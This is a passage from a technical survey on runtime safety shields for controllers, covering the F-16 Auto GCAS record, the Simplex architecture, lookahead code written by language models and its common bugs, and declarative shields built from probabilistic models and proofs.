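A system with only one recovery manoeuvre may also have to take over earlier than a system with several, because a turn might still clear a ridge ahead after a straight pull-up no longer can. Engineers have tried versions with three or more manoeuvres on small drones and cargo aircraft, and these take over when only one manoeuvre still works. Trombetta's Air Force thesis, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, describes such a version. The F-16 kept the single manoeuvre, which engineers can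 verify in advance and pilots know from their own training.

### Tests and service record

Development took more than two decades on a research aircraft, the AFTI/F-16. By 2009 the system had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 evaluation pilots, and Skoog credits it with preventing the loss of that aircraft in 1995.

Engineers planned to simulate every test run of the version meant for service before flying it. Over smooth terrain, the first runs were to start the recovery with at least 4 seconds available, and later ones with 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds. The crew could stop the sequence whenever they became uncomfortable. According to Air Combat Command, the tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were a representative sample, the failure rate was below about 0.18% at 95% confidence, but they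 may not represent emergencies because test crews choose their terrain and expect the manoeuvre.

The system entered service in autumn 2014 as a software update for F-16s with digital flight controls. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) announced it that September. More than 600 aircraft had it by 2016, and the F-35 received it in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it too.

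Air Combat Command had counted four saves by May 2016. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures are unchanged either because the system saved no more F-16s in those three years or because nobody updated the count.

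The number of saves doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out false activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this type. The saves alone can't confirm that percentage, but they show that the system has worked in real emergencies, saving slightly more than one aircraft a year up to 2023.

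### Crashes it does not prevent

Auto GCAS doesn't protect against mid-air collisions, which AFRL says cause about 24% of F-16 losses. A combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later reported that the system still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange positions. Auto GCAS also relies on stored terrain data, so it cannot react to an obstacle missing from that data.

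Older F-16s with analogue flight controls need new wiring and a special computer before they can use the system. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot flying without it fainted, and his aircraft dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He regained consciousness after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports.

Four weeks later, another of Taiwan's upgraded F-16s disappeared at night. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. Many people in Taiwan called for faster installation, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes data from that computer and would not have worked if the computer had failed. A fault of this kind can therefore disable the safeguard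 while also leaving the pilot without the information he needs to avoid the ground himself.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, an engineering practice decades older than shields for reinforcement learning. Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. In civil aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

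A common solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor and a switch transfer control from a complex primary controller to a simple backup when danger approaches. Engineers mainly verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, so they can change the primary controller without repeating that work.

Like Bastani's recoverability check, Auto GCAS simulates its backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit approach. But the simulated recovery in Auto GCAS ends in a climb instead of at rest. No aircraft can climb forever, so clearing one ridge does not guarantee that the aircraft will stay safe, and the system has to keep checking after it has returned control.

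Several safeguards on one aircraft can conflict. For example, a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft might lead into the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate safeguards are each easier to verify, but the switch between them has to handle the most urgent danger first and may let the aircraft violate a less important limit, such as the edge of a permitted area.

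Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it where a simple controller could do the whole job, and they don't think it removes the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

### What the record shows about learned controllers

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its service record comes from aircraft flown by human pilots. Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network controllers, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about the networks themselves. A standard for unmanned aircraft, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, already gives recommendations for runtime assurance.

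AI has begun to fly modified F-16s. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a test programme in which a human supervises the AI. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that another modified F-16 used infrared data to guide itself into position against a real aircraft. These flights are evidence of what AI can do in a fighter, but evidence for runtime assurance would have to include when an automatic safeguard overrode a learned controller and what happened next, as the Auto GCAS tests did for human pilots.

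The simulated recovery would work the same way with a neural network in control, but other parts of the design depend on the pilot. The 1.5-second limit is based on human comfort, so a safeguard for a network could intervene earlier. A pilot will probably not dive again after being pulled out of a dive, whereas a network may propose the same action as soon as it regains control, like the robot at the pillar. When a fault keeps Auto GCAS inactive, the design relies on the pilot to fly safely, but an aircraft without a pilot would be left under the control of the unchecked network.

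## Controllers written as programs that simulate ahead

Auto GCAS is a separate system that takes control from the pilot. An engineer can also build the lookahead into the controller's program, so that the same code proposes an action, simulates it and decides whether to carry it out. Language models now write some of these programs.

### The pattern in code

In the Python below, `policy` is the learned controller, `world` is the program's model in its current state, and `ALTERNATIVES` lists other actions in a fixed order:

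```python
def choose_action(world, policy, H, deadline):
    proposal = policy.act(world.observe())
    for action in [proposal] + ALTERNATIVES:
        if monotonic() > deadline:         # clock time
            break
        sim, pilot = deepcopy(world), deepcopy(policy)
        sim.step(action)
        for _ in range(H - 1):
            if sim.crashed():
                break
            sim.step(pilot.act(sim.observe()))
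        if not sim.crashed():
            return action
    return LAST_RESORT
```

For each action, the program copies the state, applies the action, runs a copy of the controller for the remaining steps and checks for a crash. It returns the first action that doesn't lead to a crash in the simulation.

Suppose the toy car starts at (9, 4) with a controller that always holds its speed, a horizon of H = 3 and braking as the first alternative. Holding leads to (5, 4), (1, 4) and (−3, 4), which is a crash. Braking once and then holding leads to (6, 3), (3, 3) and (0, 3), so the program brakes. Repeating the check at every step brings the car to rest at a gap of 2. With H = 2, the program would have let the car hold its speed at the first step, after which a crash would have been unavoidable.

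The program simulates only one run per action, so its computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon, unlike that of a full search. If a braking controller drives the simulated copy instead, and the run must end at rest, the program becomes Bastani's recovery check.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

Several mistakes in such code cause no error message. One is changing the real state during the simulation. In Python, `sim = world` gives the same object a second name instead of copying it. At (9, 4), simulating three steps of holding would then change the program's record of the car to (−3, 4). The braking test would start from there and fail, although braking was safe.

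A shallow copy duplicates the car's own numbers but still shares the list of other vehicles with the original, so every simulation moves those vehicles in the real record. If the controller uses the game itself as its model, the moves it simulates really happen. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the instructions for an agent that has to cross slippery ice emphasize that a preview does not execute anything in the real environment.

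Many networks carry memory from one step to the next to keep track of things that are out of view. The program must also copy this memory before it simulates ahead with the network. Otherwise, the memory will contain observations that never occurred. If the memory also includes the last action, then after an override the program must store the action it executed, not the one it rejected.

The simulation's time step has to match the controller's. If an Atari controller chooses an action every four frames but its simulation advances one frame per step, a 15-step lookahead covers a quarter of a second instead of a full second. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind-Studio* that the player rarely moves measurably in a single frame. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a jump takes eight frames to reach its highest point.

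If the random number generator is part of `world`, `deepcopy` copies it too, and the simulation draws the same numbers that the real game is about to draw. The program can then predict every gust of wind in tests, which would be impossible on a real machine, so the results make it look better than it is. Giving each copy a fresh seed removes this advantage, but the program then has to sample several runs per action, as latent shielding does.

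The simulation also has to move the other agents. If two toy cars approach each other at speed 4, each needs 6 units to stop, so they need a gap of 12 even if both brake at once. A program that treats the other car as parked would accept a gap of 6.

Even an accurate simulator makes wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a coding agent rewrote a simulated robot arm's controller between attempts to stack one cube on another. A sign error and a wrong camera convention shifted the cubes' estimated positions by 5 to 8 cm, and the first seven versions never succeeded. Correcting both errors raised the success rate to 45%, and later changes raised it to 91%. These controllers don't simulate ahead, but if they did, the same errors would have made every simulated run start with the cubes in the wrong positions.

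When every alternative fails, a Python function without a final `return` returns `None`, and the software that receives it may stop or do something arbitrary. Kumar's framework sends a zero action if the controller raises an error, and goes back to the previous controller if a new one doesn't compile. The last resort has to suit the machine, because a zero action keeps the robot arm still but makes the toy car hold its speed, which at (9, 4) makes a crash certain.

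A fallback action can also hide a fault in the controller. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) warn the language model that writes their controllers not to import a module that doesn't exist. A controller with such an import loads normally but fails at every step, so the game uses the fallback action for the whole episode.

Finally, the program has to choose an action before its deadline. The code above checks the clock only between runs, so it can overrun the deadline by up to the length of one run. It may also run out of time before testing every alternative, so it should test the one most likely to be safe right after the proposed action.

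### 174 steel-rolling programs and a stall

Most of the control programs that language models have written recently don't simulate ahead. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) studies hot steel rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, a controller sets the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these controllers as Python programs and revised them using feedback from a physics simulator.

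The finished programs react only to the present state. All simulation happens before rolling begins, first to score the programs and then to choose among them. For each new job, an operator can simulate the whole job with several programs and use the one that does best.

Siboni and colleagues audited all 174 programs from two collections by three main methods:

- Static analysis examines the code without running it. It looks for problems such as forbidden operations, unguarded divisions and outputs that might leave their permitted range.
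- Z3, an automatic solver, searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input within the stated ranges.
- Property-based testing runs each program on 200 random inputs and 7 difficult ones, and checks the properties that Z3 could not handle.

Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 programs. No program ever outputs a negative reduction, a reduction beyond the mill's limit or one that would make the slab thinner than its target. Each program receives a list of permitted reductions, as a controller does under pre-shielding, and the simulator enforces the list. The proof succeeds for every program because it shows that every reduction on the list has the three properties, so it depends more on the list than on the programs.

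The highest-scoring program nevertheless failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range it had been developed for. In one of them, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm and got stuck at 5.400015 mm. In simplified form, the relevant code is:

```python
remaining = thickness - target           # 3.400015
if 0 < remaining <= max_reduction:       # limit: 3.4
    return remaining                     # finish in one pass
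return thickness * (1 - exp(-0.1))       # about 0.5
```

The remaining thickness exceeded the limit by 0.000015 mm, so the program skipped the finishing pass and commanded a reduction of about 0.5 mm. Reductions below 1 mm have no effect in the simulated mill, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the same command until the job ran out of passes.

The audit missed this because none of its 11 specifications required progress. Siboni and colleagues give one that would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed, the program must command at least 1 mm. The fault also occurs within the audited ranges. With a target of 5 mm, the program commands 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm, which the mill would ignore.

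Lookahead code that tests only for crashes would also miss the stall, because nothing unsafe happens. Simulating whole jobs reveals it. One of the 42 jobs failed when the operator could choose among four programs from the same collection, and none failed when the four programs came from the other collection.

A program can also detect a lack of progress while it runs. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a program that the coding agent Codex wrote to play the Atari game *Breakout*. The program returned the ball indefinitely along a path with no bricks left on it. Codex added a rule that shifts the paddle's target after a long period without points, and the score rose from 387 to 507.

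The steel audit also didn't cover the forces in the mill. Over 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded the force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller. The audit examined the programs' outputs, but force and torque depend on what happens to the steel. Simulating each pass first would have predicted these violations, because the tests used the same simulator in place of a real mill.

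The audit software also had errors. It tested some programs with incorrect lists of permitted actions, which made 22 of them look faulty. It also reported invalid proofs for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction. When the Z3 translator reached code it could not handle, it kept an old value, so it treated the best program's reduction as a constant 0. After the correction, Z3 could not decide this property for any of the 174 programs.

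### Reacting in microseconds or planning in milliseconds

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly tell the language model to write a controller without search, simulation or lookahead. They compare the results with those of WorldCoder, which uses a language model to write a simulator in Python and then plans with that simulator while playing. They also compare against ReAct, in which a language model chooses every action itself, and a neural network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

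| Method | What happens before an action | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | Runs a reactive program | 11.4 microseconds |
| PPO | Evaluates a neural network | 76.5 microseconds |
| WorldCoder | Plans with a written simulator | 46 milliseconds |
| ReAct | Queries a language model | 1.29 seconds |

At 60 frames per second, each frame of an Atari game lasts about 17 milliseconds, so WorldCoder's planning takes nearly three frames per action. This is an average over the actions in each plan, and individual pauses can be longer.

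The reactive programs scored higher than WorldCoder in all six Atari games. In *Pong*, they scored 18 and WorldCoder scored −19. A reactive program can include a prediction if the prediction can be written as a formula. The first *Pong* controllers moved the paddle to the ball's current height and often arrived late. A revised version aimed for the height the ball would reach in five steps at its current speed and tolerated smaller errors, which raised the score from −8 to 18.

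WorldCoder may have lost because of errors in its simulator, so the results don't show that lookahead is useless. To separate the effect of simulator errors from that of planning, Ahmed and colleagues cite published scores for a planner that used the true simulator in ten simulated movement tasks. The reactive programs beat even this planner in six of them, so its planning method must also have been weak, at least for those tasks. Ahmed and colleagues expect planning to be preferable when a task depends on events far ahead.

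Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used a language model to evolve a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program reacts only to the present state. For example, it fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than a limit that depends on its height. It succeeded in 70% of its flights, and a PPO network succeeded in 60%. If these rates come from the 10 test flights the paper describes for scoring programs, the difference is one flight. A flight counts as a success only if it earns at least 200 points, so some of the failures may not have been crashes.

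### Checking the first five steps of a plan

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks ahead using rules instead of physics. The system learns what each action in a new environment requires and changes. In a world of blocks, for instance, a robot can pick up a block only if its arm is empty, and afterwards the arm is no longer empty.

While the system is learning these rules, the language model GPT-4o proposes a plan. Before carrying it out, the system checks the first five actions in order:

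1. It tests whether the current facts meet the action's requirements.
2. If they do, it updates the facts with the action's effects and moves on.
3. If they don't, it rejects the action and draws new ones from the language model until one is valid.

A plan that picks up a green block and then a yellow one fails at the second action, because the arm is still holding the green block. The check can find this without using images or moving the robot. Once the learned rules are good enough, a conventional planner uses them to search for a complete plan that reaches the goal.

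Each cell in the table gives Zhu and colleagues' result with the five-step check, then without it. The accuracy score, F1, falls when learned conditions are missing or wrong.

| Environment | Accuracy of the rules | Restarts | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED (household tasks) | 91 / 76 | 24 / 29 | 158 / 151 |
| RTFM (fighting monsters) | 100 / 100 | 10 / 59 | 135 / 306 |
| Overcooked-AI (shared kitchen) | 100 / 100 | 13 / 72 | 119 / 463 |

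The check prevented many restarts in the two games. In the household tasks, it mainly improved the rules and did not reduce the number of actions. A restart means a plan did not reach its goal, so these numbers don't measure accidents.

The check depends on the rules learned so far. It lets an impossible action through if the rules omit a requirement, and it blocks a useful action if they include a false one. To limit the second problem, the system draws a new set of rules each round, including each doubtful requirement with a probability that matches the system's confidence in it.

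### Programs that simulate before every action

Weng's controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, is the clearest example of lookahead inside a program written by a language model. Codex first wrote a reactive controller with a rhythmic gait, which scored 3,162. It then added planning, and the score rose above 6,000. At every step, the program samples dozens of short sequences of small corrections to the gait, tries them in a local copy of the physics simulator and executes only the first correction of the best sequence. The next search starts from the rest of that sequence.

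This improvement suggests that short simulations can greatly improve a controller that already works. But the evidence is a blog post with experiment reports written by Codex itself, and the score measures reward, not how often the robot fell.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), ordinary code tries every permitted command in a copy of a text game. An evaluator called Jev is then given each command's result and chooses a command. At steps where a wrong command looked attractive, these previews raised the share of correct choices from 36% to 79%. A simple rule that compared words did worse with the same previews, so the method of choosing among simulated outcomes also matters.

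In both cases the program had an accurate simulator. Dong and colleagues had a language model write the simulator as well. Their program previews each possible action for 8 or 16 frames, and a second language model chooses among the previews. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the preview of the chosen action matched the player's actual position exactly 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, PoE-World, in the same test.

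Even the better simulator was therefore wrong about half the time. The test also leaves out the enemies' final positions, because Dong and colleagues consider them easier to predict. A crash check would need those positions as well as the player's, so the test can't show how many deaths the previews would have predicted.

More lookahead can also make a program more efficient without making it safer. *From Events to Reasoning* (2026) tests a rule-based controller with lookahead horizons of 0, 8 and 16 steps. The controller passed all ten tasks at each horizon, and its total number of steps on the eight solvable tasks fell from 94 to 64 to 56. These totals exclude the computation used for lookahead.

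None of these studies reports crash rates for the same program with and without its lookahead, although switching off the simulation and counting crashes would be a simple experiment. The closest result comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who tested their method on *Flappy Bird*, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes and a collision ends the game. Their reactive program survived all 20,000 steps of the test, while WorldCoder, planning with the simulator it had written, scored one point before it crashed. But the two programs differ in much more than lookahead, so the result shows only that a program that simulates ahead can crash sooner than one that doesn't.

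## Rules or lookahead code: what each gains and gives up

Researchers have rarely tried a declarative shield and lookahead code on the same machine, so any comparison must rely mostly on separate studies. The tasks and controllers in those studies differ too much to allow a ranking by crash rate.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) is an exception. It applies four safeguards to the same satellite docking task. Two are explicit, meaning they check each action against a safe set that engineers worked out in advance. The other two are implicit and simulate a backup controller instead. Each kind has one version that switches to the backup when a check fails and another that computes the safe action closest to the proposed one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, computing the closest action intervenes more smoothly and gradually than switching.

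All four safeguards kept the satellite safe in real time. The explicit ones needed less computing time, and the paper recommends them wherever engineers can define a suitable safe set. Defining one becomes harder as the dynamics and safety requirements grow more complex, which makes simulation a popular choice. The effort involved also depends heavily on how engineers write the rule.

### A formula, a threshold and a mask

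Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, try to make declarative shields usable for people without training in formal methods. Their MiniGridSafe is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield in a few lines:

```python
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="cliff.prism",
    property='Pmin=? [ F "AgentLava" ]',
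)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.01))
```

The first file contains the model in PRISM, a language for describing states and the probabilities of moving between them. MiniGridSafe generates this file from the grid world. In the property, `F` means "eventually", and `Pmin=?` means the lowest probability that any choice of actions can achieve. The whole line is a query for the probability that the agent ends up in lava if it acts as safely as possible.

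Before training starts, a solver answers this question for every state and every first action. It uses the same calculation as for the toy car with unreliable brakes, but without a limit on the number of steps. During training, the library looks up the current state and gives the learning algorithm a mask of the actions whose risk is within the threshold. If no action passes, the mask allows only the least risky ones.

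In the first of two experiments, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava. It has a 0.1 chance of slipping north or south, depending on how the tile tilts. The risk is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 where two slips in a row would put the agent in the lava, and about 0.001 where it would take three, so a stricter threshold keeps the agent further away. Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged the results over five training runs. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early and seldom fell into the lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

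The few falls are consistent with the guarantee. The threshold limits the risk of each action, and Heck and colleagues showed that the risks of many actions within such a limit can add up to a much larger total.

In the second experiment, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent on a fixed patrol route. The generated model leaves out the route and lets the opponent make the worst possible moves. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to do both. The unshielded agent kept getting caught, and its reward stayed low. The worst-case assumption worked well on this grid, but in a narrow corridor it could make the shield block every way past an opponent whose real route leaves plenty of room.

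The solver handles every state individually, so the toolkit works only for small state spaces. For a world outside MiniGridSafe, the user also has to write the PRISM model and a function that translates each observation into a state of that model.

### Rules with uncertain facts

Instead of a model of the whole environment, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use sensor readings and rules about what is dangerous. They write both in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities:

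```
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- act(accelerate), obstacle(front).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The first line gives an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. The second gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates toward an obstacle, and the third defines "safe" as "no crash". Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

The shield multiplies the controller's probability for each action by that action's probability of being safe, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a controller accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and braking is always safe. The products are 0.14 and 0.5, so the shielded controller accelerates with probability 0.14/0.64 ≈ 0.22. The chance of a crash at this step falls from 0.36 to about 0.16. A risky action becomes less likely, but the shield rules it out only if the program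 gives it zero probability of being safe.

Yang and colleagues tested this in three games, with five training runs in each setting. With noisy sensors, their controllers had 51.3% fewer violations than controllers without a shield and 24.5% fewer than controllers with a conventional shield, which had to round each sensor reading to 0 or 1. Rewards were also slightly higher. Yang and colleagues combine the shield with a training penalty for unsafe behaviour, which accounts for part of the improvement.

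A declarative rule can be as short-sighted as a one-step simulation. In a car-racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass was but not how fast the car was moving, so the rule ignored momentum.

Yang and colleagues also extended the rules to cover several future steps of a Pacman game. ProbLog compiles a program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and this circuit grew rapidly as the rules covered more steps. Returns and violations in the table are normalised.

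| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | no result | no result |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%, but the evaluation took 66 times as long. A rule that describes the future step by step can therefore be limited by exponential growth, as a forward search is.

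*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by learning the long-term risk. Its controller chooses among four routines, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. The safety of a routine is the product of the safety of its steps, so five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77. A safety critic predicts this product, and the shield uses the prediction to reweight the routines.

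The tests used a simulated city where, at each step, the vehicle had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move. Over ten training runs, the new shield had 98% fewer violations than a one-step logic shield if the critic had trained beforehand, and 75% fewer if it learned alongside the controller. Training the critic beforehand requires a separate phase of data collection, which may itself cause violations. On a larger map, controllers with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Unshielded controllers that chose single moves also failed there, so choosing routines instead of single moves itself made the task easier.

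### A rule with a machine-checked proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, derive shields from proofs about the equations of motion. Their basic example is a train at position x with speed v, which must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The shield always permits braking. It permits acceleration only if

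x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for T seconds, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. The formula serves the same purpose as the toy car's braking check but requires no simulation.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true however long the train runs. The invariant here is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train would stop in time if it braked now. An expert can use a proof assistant to show that every permitted action preserves this condition, so the guarantee has no time limit.

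Such a shield can be far too cautious if the designer doesn't know the track. Suppose the brakes slow the train by 1 m/s² on level ground, and a downhill slope may reduce that by up to half. At 20 m/s, the shield must allow 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres for stopping. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s², then 20²/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 222 metres are enough.

Feng and colleagues therefore prove the rule for a family of tracks, with the limit on the slope as a parameter. The shield tightens this limit as the train takes measurements. Because the measurements are noisy, each tightening has a small probability of error, which the shield subtracts from a fixed budget. The probability of a violation over the whole run is then at most the initial budget. When the budget is used up, the shield stops tightening the limit, and the train continues safely under the last one.

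A learned component decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it is not given the measured values. If it were, it could keep only the most favourable ones, and the statistics would no longer be valid.

The next table gives the average reward after training, with more being better. The fixed shield uses the same proof but makes no measurements.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
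|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either shield. The proof implies this for simulators that match its assumptions, so the experiment mainly measures how much reward is lost by using a shield. In every task, adaptation recovered more than half of the reward lost with the fixed shield. In the river task, the robot has to find a bridge with a lamp. Without measurements, the shield could never verify that the robot was on the bridge, so the robot could not learn to cross.

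Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time during training. The designer's work is harder to measure. An expert has to write the model, the invariant and the rules for using measurements, then prove that they fit together. Software can complete many of these proofs automatically, but some need a person's help.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares three basic designs. The first covers MiniGridSafe and the train, the second covers the search in the Atari emulator, and the third covers Bastani's recovery check.

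| | Rule solved or proved in advance | Search for a safe path | Simulated backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | As long as the specification covers, possibly unlimited | Up to the horizon | Unlimited, from a recoverable state |
| Model | Transitions or equations that a solver or proof can handle | A simulator that can return to a saved state | A simulator and a proven invariant set |
| Computation | Mostly before deployment | At every step, exponential at worst | At every step, proportional to the horizon |
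| Material to review | Specification, model, solver or proof | Crash test, simulator, search | Crash test, simulator, backup, invariant set |
| After a change | New solution or proof, unless a parameter covers the change | New data for the simulator | New data for the simulator |
| Usual error | Needless override | False pass | Needless override |

How long a guarantee lasts depends more on what the safeguard requires of the last state it checks than on whether the safeguard is a rule or code. The Atari search requires only that this state isn't a violation, while Bastani's simulation has to end in an invariant set. Feng and colleagues observe that methods that analyse safety at runtime mostly give guarantees for a limited horizon, but Bastani's method shows that such methods can avoid this limit.

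Lookahead code has the advantage when a system is easier to run than to describe. A program can search an Atari game without a list of its transitions, because the emulator produces them on demand. The solver behind MiniGridSafe needs all of its environment's transitions at once. A proof about equations can cover infinitely many speeds and positions, but only if the equations are simple enough to reason about. The equations for an F-16 in a dive are too complex for this, so Auto GCAS simulates the aircraft's motion.

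Once the solver has finished, MiniGridSafe only looks up the current state, while the planning shield of Banerjee and colleagues took 0.4 seconds for each override. But a safeguard written as a rule can also be slow. The four-step logic program for Pacman took 27 seconds to evaluate.

Simulation handles changes in the environment more easily than rules do, provided that the simulator receives data about them. If someone adds a lava tile to a MiniGridSafe world, the solver has to start again with a new model. Bastani's check needs only the position of a new obstacle. Auto GCAS needs new terrain data when someone builds a tower, but no new program. The adaptive train shield can handle a new hill by taking measurements, but a second train on the same track would require a new proof.

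The usual errors follow from how each design handles unknowns. A rule such as the water-tank shield's is written for the worst case, while the search treats everything beyond its horizon as safe. The recovery check rejects whatever it can't complete in time. Any of the three designs can produce a false pass if the model leaves out something that can happen.

### Is a rule easier to audit?

Engineers often prefer rules because a reviewer can read them. The lava property in MiniGridSafe is one line long and hard to misunderstand, but the positions of the lava tiles and the chance of slipping are in the PRISM file, not in the property. If that file gave the chance of slipping as 0.001 instead of 0.1, a shield with a threshold of 0.01 would let the agent walk right beside the lava, and a reviewer who read only the property wouldn't see the change.

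Pranger and Könighofer write that the user need not "write or inspect" the model. This is reasonable for their grid worlds because the same library defines the world and generates the model. The two can differ only if the translation has a fault. No library defines a factory floor, so somebody has to check the model against the real floor.

One line in the logic program of Ascari and colleagues shows how easily a sensible rule can be wrong:

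```
safe_next :- action(stop).
```

The line rates stopping as safe in every situation, and it appears even in the program for the map where the vehicle has a 30% chance of repeating its last move. On that map, a vehicle that has just driven toward a pedestrian and now chooses to stop may drive on and hit them. A reviewer who saw only the program would probably still approve the line. The error matters mainly for the one-step shield, because the routines consist of moves, and it may account for some of that shield's extra violations.

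A rule is therefore easier to audit than lookahead code only if the reviewer can also audit the model. The reviewer doesn't have to read a search procedure, but must trust a solver or proof tool.

### The specification inside the code

Lookahead code runs the simulator and looks for crashes, so it needs a function that recognises a crash. That function is a specification written in code. The Atari search needed 43 such functions.

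Other parts of the specification are harder to find in lookahead code. The toy car's two checks used the same crash test but treated the end of the horizon differently. What the code permits also depends on the length of the horizon, the response to a missed deadline and the last-resort action. A reviewer has to collect these from different places in the program, whereas most of them appear together in a declarative shield.

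Both kinds can also leave out a requirement, as the steel-rolling stall showed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a deadline turns progress into a safety property, for example "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes". A solver can enforce the deadline if the model includes a clock. Lookahead code can also check it, but code that simulates only a few seconds ahead will detect a miss only when the deadline is near, unless it also estimates the time still needed.

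For small systems, engineers can compare the two kinds of shield directly. Heck and colleagues show how to turn any shield that replaces actions into one that lists exactly the actions the original would leave unchanged. An engineer can therefore run the lookahead code in every state, record which actions it accepts and compare these with the solver's mask. Each difference indicates a short horizon, a weak backup or a mistake in one of the two programs.

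### Combining rules and simulation

A rule can define which final states are acceptable in a short simulation. The switching filter in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) accepts an action if the state one step later lies in a safe set, and otherwise applies the backup controller's action. Wabersich and Zeilinger's plans must end in such a set after several steps.

In the toy car example, the 2-step search wrongly accepted (5, 4) because braking led to (0, 2), which is not yet a crash. With the added rule that the last state must have a gap of at least v(v−1)/2, the search rejects (5, 4), because a car at speed 2 needs a gap of 1 and this one has a gap of 0. If engineers know the exact rule for every state, they don't need the search. The combination is useful when they can prove safety only for some states, such as slow driving, and need the simulation to check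 that the car can reach one of those states.

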